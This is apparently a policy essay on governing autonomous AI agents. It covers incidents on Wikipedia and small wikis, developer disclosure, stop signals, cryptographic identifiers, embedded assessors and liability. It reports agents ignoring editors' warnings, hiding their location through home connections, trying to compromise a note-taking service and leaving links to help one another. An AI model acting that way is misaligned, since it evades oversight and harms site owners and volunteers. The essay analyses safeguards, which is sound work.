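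The editors did well to catch the agent within days, with little damage to the encyclopedia, but its writing was recognisable and it confessed when they asked. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its location by sending its traffic through home internet connections. They blocked it too, though nobody knows how many better-disguised agents they have missed.

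AI use is also hard to prove. The new policy does not allow editors to sanction people for writing style alone, because some people write rather like language models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This rule protects both innocent editors and careful agents. In September 2026, Wikipedia began warning people who paste text containing hidden traces of a chatbot, but an agent that edits the site directly doesn't need to paste anything.

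### What developers know about their own agents

Wikipedia's volunteers could read TomWikiAssist's articles, but they had little chance of noticing what OpenAI's agents were doing. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that these agents had made test edits in areas that readers don't see. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that they had changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to fetch data from other sites through it, and had tried and failed to compromise a note-taking service. They sent so many automated requests that they may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

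Wikimedia began its investigation only after reading reports about agents on other sites. It found no stolen data, but complained that the activity had been hard to trace to OpenAI. Smaller sites have even less capacity to investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks.

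OpenAI was in a much better position to investigate, because it ran the agents. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and has since said it is working on a framework for reporting such behaviour. A developer may therefore be the wrong body to decide whether to disclose an incident, even if it has better information than any outsider.

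Developers are better placed to police their customers' agents. When a company hosts a model, every step the agent takes passes through the company's computers, so it can search for abuse and close the customer's account. The company's usage policy sets the rules. Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 required agents that deal with the public to disclose that they are AI, and OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited spam and impersonation. Both companies can enforce these rules without new legislation, even against operators whose names the public doesn't know.

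MJ Rathbun's operator switched between different companies' models, which limited how much any one company could oversee. One company might have seen a search for facts about Shambaugh and another a request to edit a blog post, and neither request is suspicious on its own. Companies could warn each other about abusive customers, but they would then also share information about innocent ones. Closer monitoring would also reduce privacy, because the same records contain customers' private work.

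Developers could also publish an official stop signal, like the string that silenced TomWikiAssist, and enforce it on their own servers, so that an operator couldn't disable it by editing the agent's code. A website owner could then stop an agent without knowing who ran it. Vandals might plant the signal on other people's pages to disable useful agents, but developers could reduce that risk by making the signal apply only to the site where it appears, and only if the site's owner has posted it in a designated place.

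### Ways to identify agents

Wikimedia demands that, at a minimum, website owners be able to identify AI companies' systems easily and choose how to deal with them. Programs describe themselves in a line of text called the user agent, which they send with each request. Wikimedia's policy already asks automated visitors to include contact details there, but any program can send a false description.

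*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposed identifiers that would show whether an agent is involved in an interaction and which one, along with monitoring and records of its activity. For example, an operator could register with an issuer, perhaps an AI developer or a code-hosting platform. The issuer would check that it can reach the operator, then give the agent a cryptographic key. The agent would sign its requests with the key, and a website could verify the signature without learning the operator's name. If something went wrong, the website would complain to the issuer, which would contact the operator or cancel the key.

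When the agent TomWikiAssist named its alleged operator, Wikipedia editors could not tell whether it had exposed a real person or made somebody up, and Wikipedia strictly forbids people to reveal one another's identities. An issuer could have helped by privately passing the editors' questions to the operator.

An operator who wants to avoid responsibility can leave the signature out. An agent that controls an ordinary web browser may look like a person, as Reddit's experience with the awards study suggests. Websites could refuse all unsigned visitors, but then human readers would need some way to show that they aren't agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are real without revealing who they are. An operator could lend such a credential to an agent, though a limit of one per person would at least make it hard to run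 40 false accounts. People would also need a credential to join a gardening forum, which seems a lot to ask of communities that have worked well with pseudonyms for decades. Signatures make sense when operators want access for their agents, but a general identity check should probably be a last resort.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

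These assessors could find out about harm to bystanders much earlier than a newspaper. An assessor with access to the agents' records might have seen the messages on the German wiki while its moderator was still deleting them. But the assessors mainly study the risk from the companies' models and how well the companies manage it. They consider bystanders' experience when it is evidence of how a model behaves, as in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody appears to have appointed the assessors to represent bystanders or take their complaints.

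The companies could also ask assessors, without much difficulty, to check which outsiders an agent had contacted in each serious incident and whether the company had told those outsiders. The assessors would still be unable to stop an agent, and the company would still control the assessors' access. An evaluator can also be the operator, as in the UK test. When AISI discovered the incident, it shut off its own staff's access to the most capable models, which no outside assessor could have ordered it to do.

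### Four competing proposals

Extending ethics review to companies would not cover hobbyists, but it would suit experiments like Facebook's, in which a company studies people and knows in advance what it will do to them. *Evolving the IRB* (2016), by Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, describes the internal review process the company set up after the controversy over its experiment. Internal reviewers work for the company they are reviewing, and a company releases far more product changes than a committee could read. Both problems are manageable if the committee includes outsiders and considers only deployments that involve deception, sensitive profiling or a dangerous test with access to real people.

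Platform enforcement is faster and covers everyone who needs an account, but its record is uneven. Reddit's filters caught most of the Zurich accounts but only two of those in the awards study. Stronger filters would catch more agents but also block more people who write unusually or use privacy tools. A platform that bans accounts automatically also needs to pay for a human appeal process. Enforcement is harder on email because no single platform runs it.

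At a Senate hearing in the autumn of 2026, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause, according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*. Around the same time, Greig adds, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in an interview that AI's benefits make some harm worth tolerating. Weighing benefits against harms is reasonable, but the teacher with the chemistry wiki bore some of the harm and got none of OpenAI's revenue. Liability would shift some of the cost of such harm to the companies that earn the revenue, and would give them a reason to prevent it even where no regulator has written a rule.

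A sensible division of liability would make the operator liable for a careless goal or missing supervision, and the developer liable for agents that it runs itself or for failing to act on clear warnings. If only the developer were liable, operators would have little reason to be careful and developers may cut off risky but useful customers. Victims often can't find anyone to sue when liability falls only on the operator. Most losses are also too small for a lawsuit. US law deals with a similar problem for unlawful telemarketing calls by letting people claim $500 per call without proving a loss. Fixed damages like these would be more reasonable for agents that hide what they are or keep writing after someone tells them to stop than for every unrequested patch, where they would be excessive because an honest hobbyist who sent 200 would owe $100,000.

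If community rules had legal force, matplotlib could do more than close a proposal. A project could publish its rule on agents in a standard machine-readable format, and an operator who ignored it could owe compensation. This would suit communities better than a national rule, since one project may want agents and another may not. But it would also give moderators power over people who have good reasons to break a rule, such as a researcher testing whether a forum's moderators discriminate. The law should therefore carry no criminal penalties, apply only to agents, and require that the operator had fair notice of the rule. Enforcing the rule would still require someone to identify the operator.

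These proposals are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest, because they apply to different operators. Review suits large organisations that plan ahead. Liability works on operators who have money and whom a court can find. For everyone else, platforms and communities have to do most of the enforcement, and legal backing helps mainly by making platforms take a community's complaint seriously.

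### Who should enforce each safeguard

| Safeguard | Best-placed institution | Where this is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent to deception or profiling | Ethics committees for researchers, data protection regulators for others | People who never apply for review |
| Community permission | The community, with controls from its platform | Agents that pass as people |
| Disclosure | Developers and platforms | Models that run on the operator's own computer |
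| Prior review | Committees with outside members, at universities and large companies | Hobbyists and small firms |
| Limits on burden | Platforms | Email |
| Debriefing and repair | The operator, under pressure from platforms and regulators | Operators who stay anonymous |
| Containment of tests | The organisation running the test, with outside assessors checking | Assessors can't stop a test |

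Developers and platforms should enforce disclosure because they can build it into the product, for example by labelling machine accounts automatically. Communities can demand disclosure, but they usually can't check it. Permission should come from each community, because a platform that decided on behalf of 200 projects would override the ones that disagreed.

Repair has to start with the operator, which knows the agent's goal and may have its records. Platforms can notify the people affected, as GitHub did after the UK test. A regulator is needed when the operator refuses, or when the operator is also the developer and would prefer to keep the incident secret. An outside assessor can give the regulator evidence if the assessor's agreement allows it.

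### Anonymous operators with open-weight models

These measures work least well against an anonymous operator who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer has no record of what the agent does and can't switch it off. It can't withdraw the model either, because copies remain in circulation, as happened with GPT-4chan. No ethics committee or assessor has any connection with the operator, and a court doesn't know whom to name in an order.

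The agent still needs identifiable companies to provide its email address, its code account and usually its web hosting. A court can order these companies to reveal what they know about a customer, but a lawsuit costs far more than an hour of a maintainer's time is worth. Even without a lawsuit, an email provider could limit how many strangers a new account may contact in a day, and a code site could require a working human contact before an account proposes changes to other people's projects. A determined operator could still spread the work over many accounts, at some expense.

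The makers of agent software could do more to enforce consent and disclosure. OpenClaw's users choose their own model, but they all start from the same software. By default, it could add an AI notice to outgoing messages, limit the agent to contacting ten strangers a day, and hold posts about named people until the operator has read them. Anyone could remove these defaults, since the software is free to modify, but many people wouldn't bother, and most of the operators in the known cases were careless rather than malicious.

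Defaults won't restrain someone who wants to deceive a maintainer. The maintainer then has little to rely on except careful review and help from people like Demir, and small projects have the fewest people to provide either. James Ranson, the maintainer of a project called Trickster, told Axios that smaller maintainers were "just praying" not to become the next target. Developers and platforms that profit from agents could pay for reviewers whom small projects could call on. This would take some of the work off volunteers, though it would not identify the operator.
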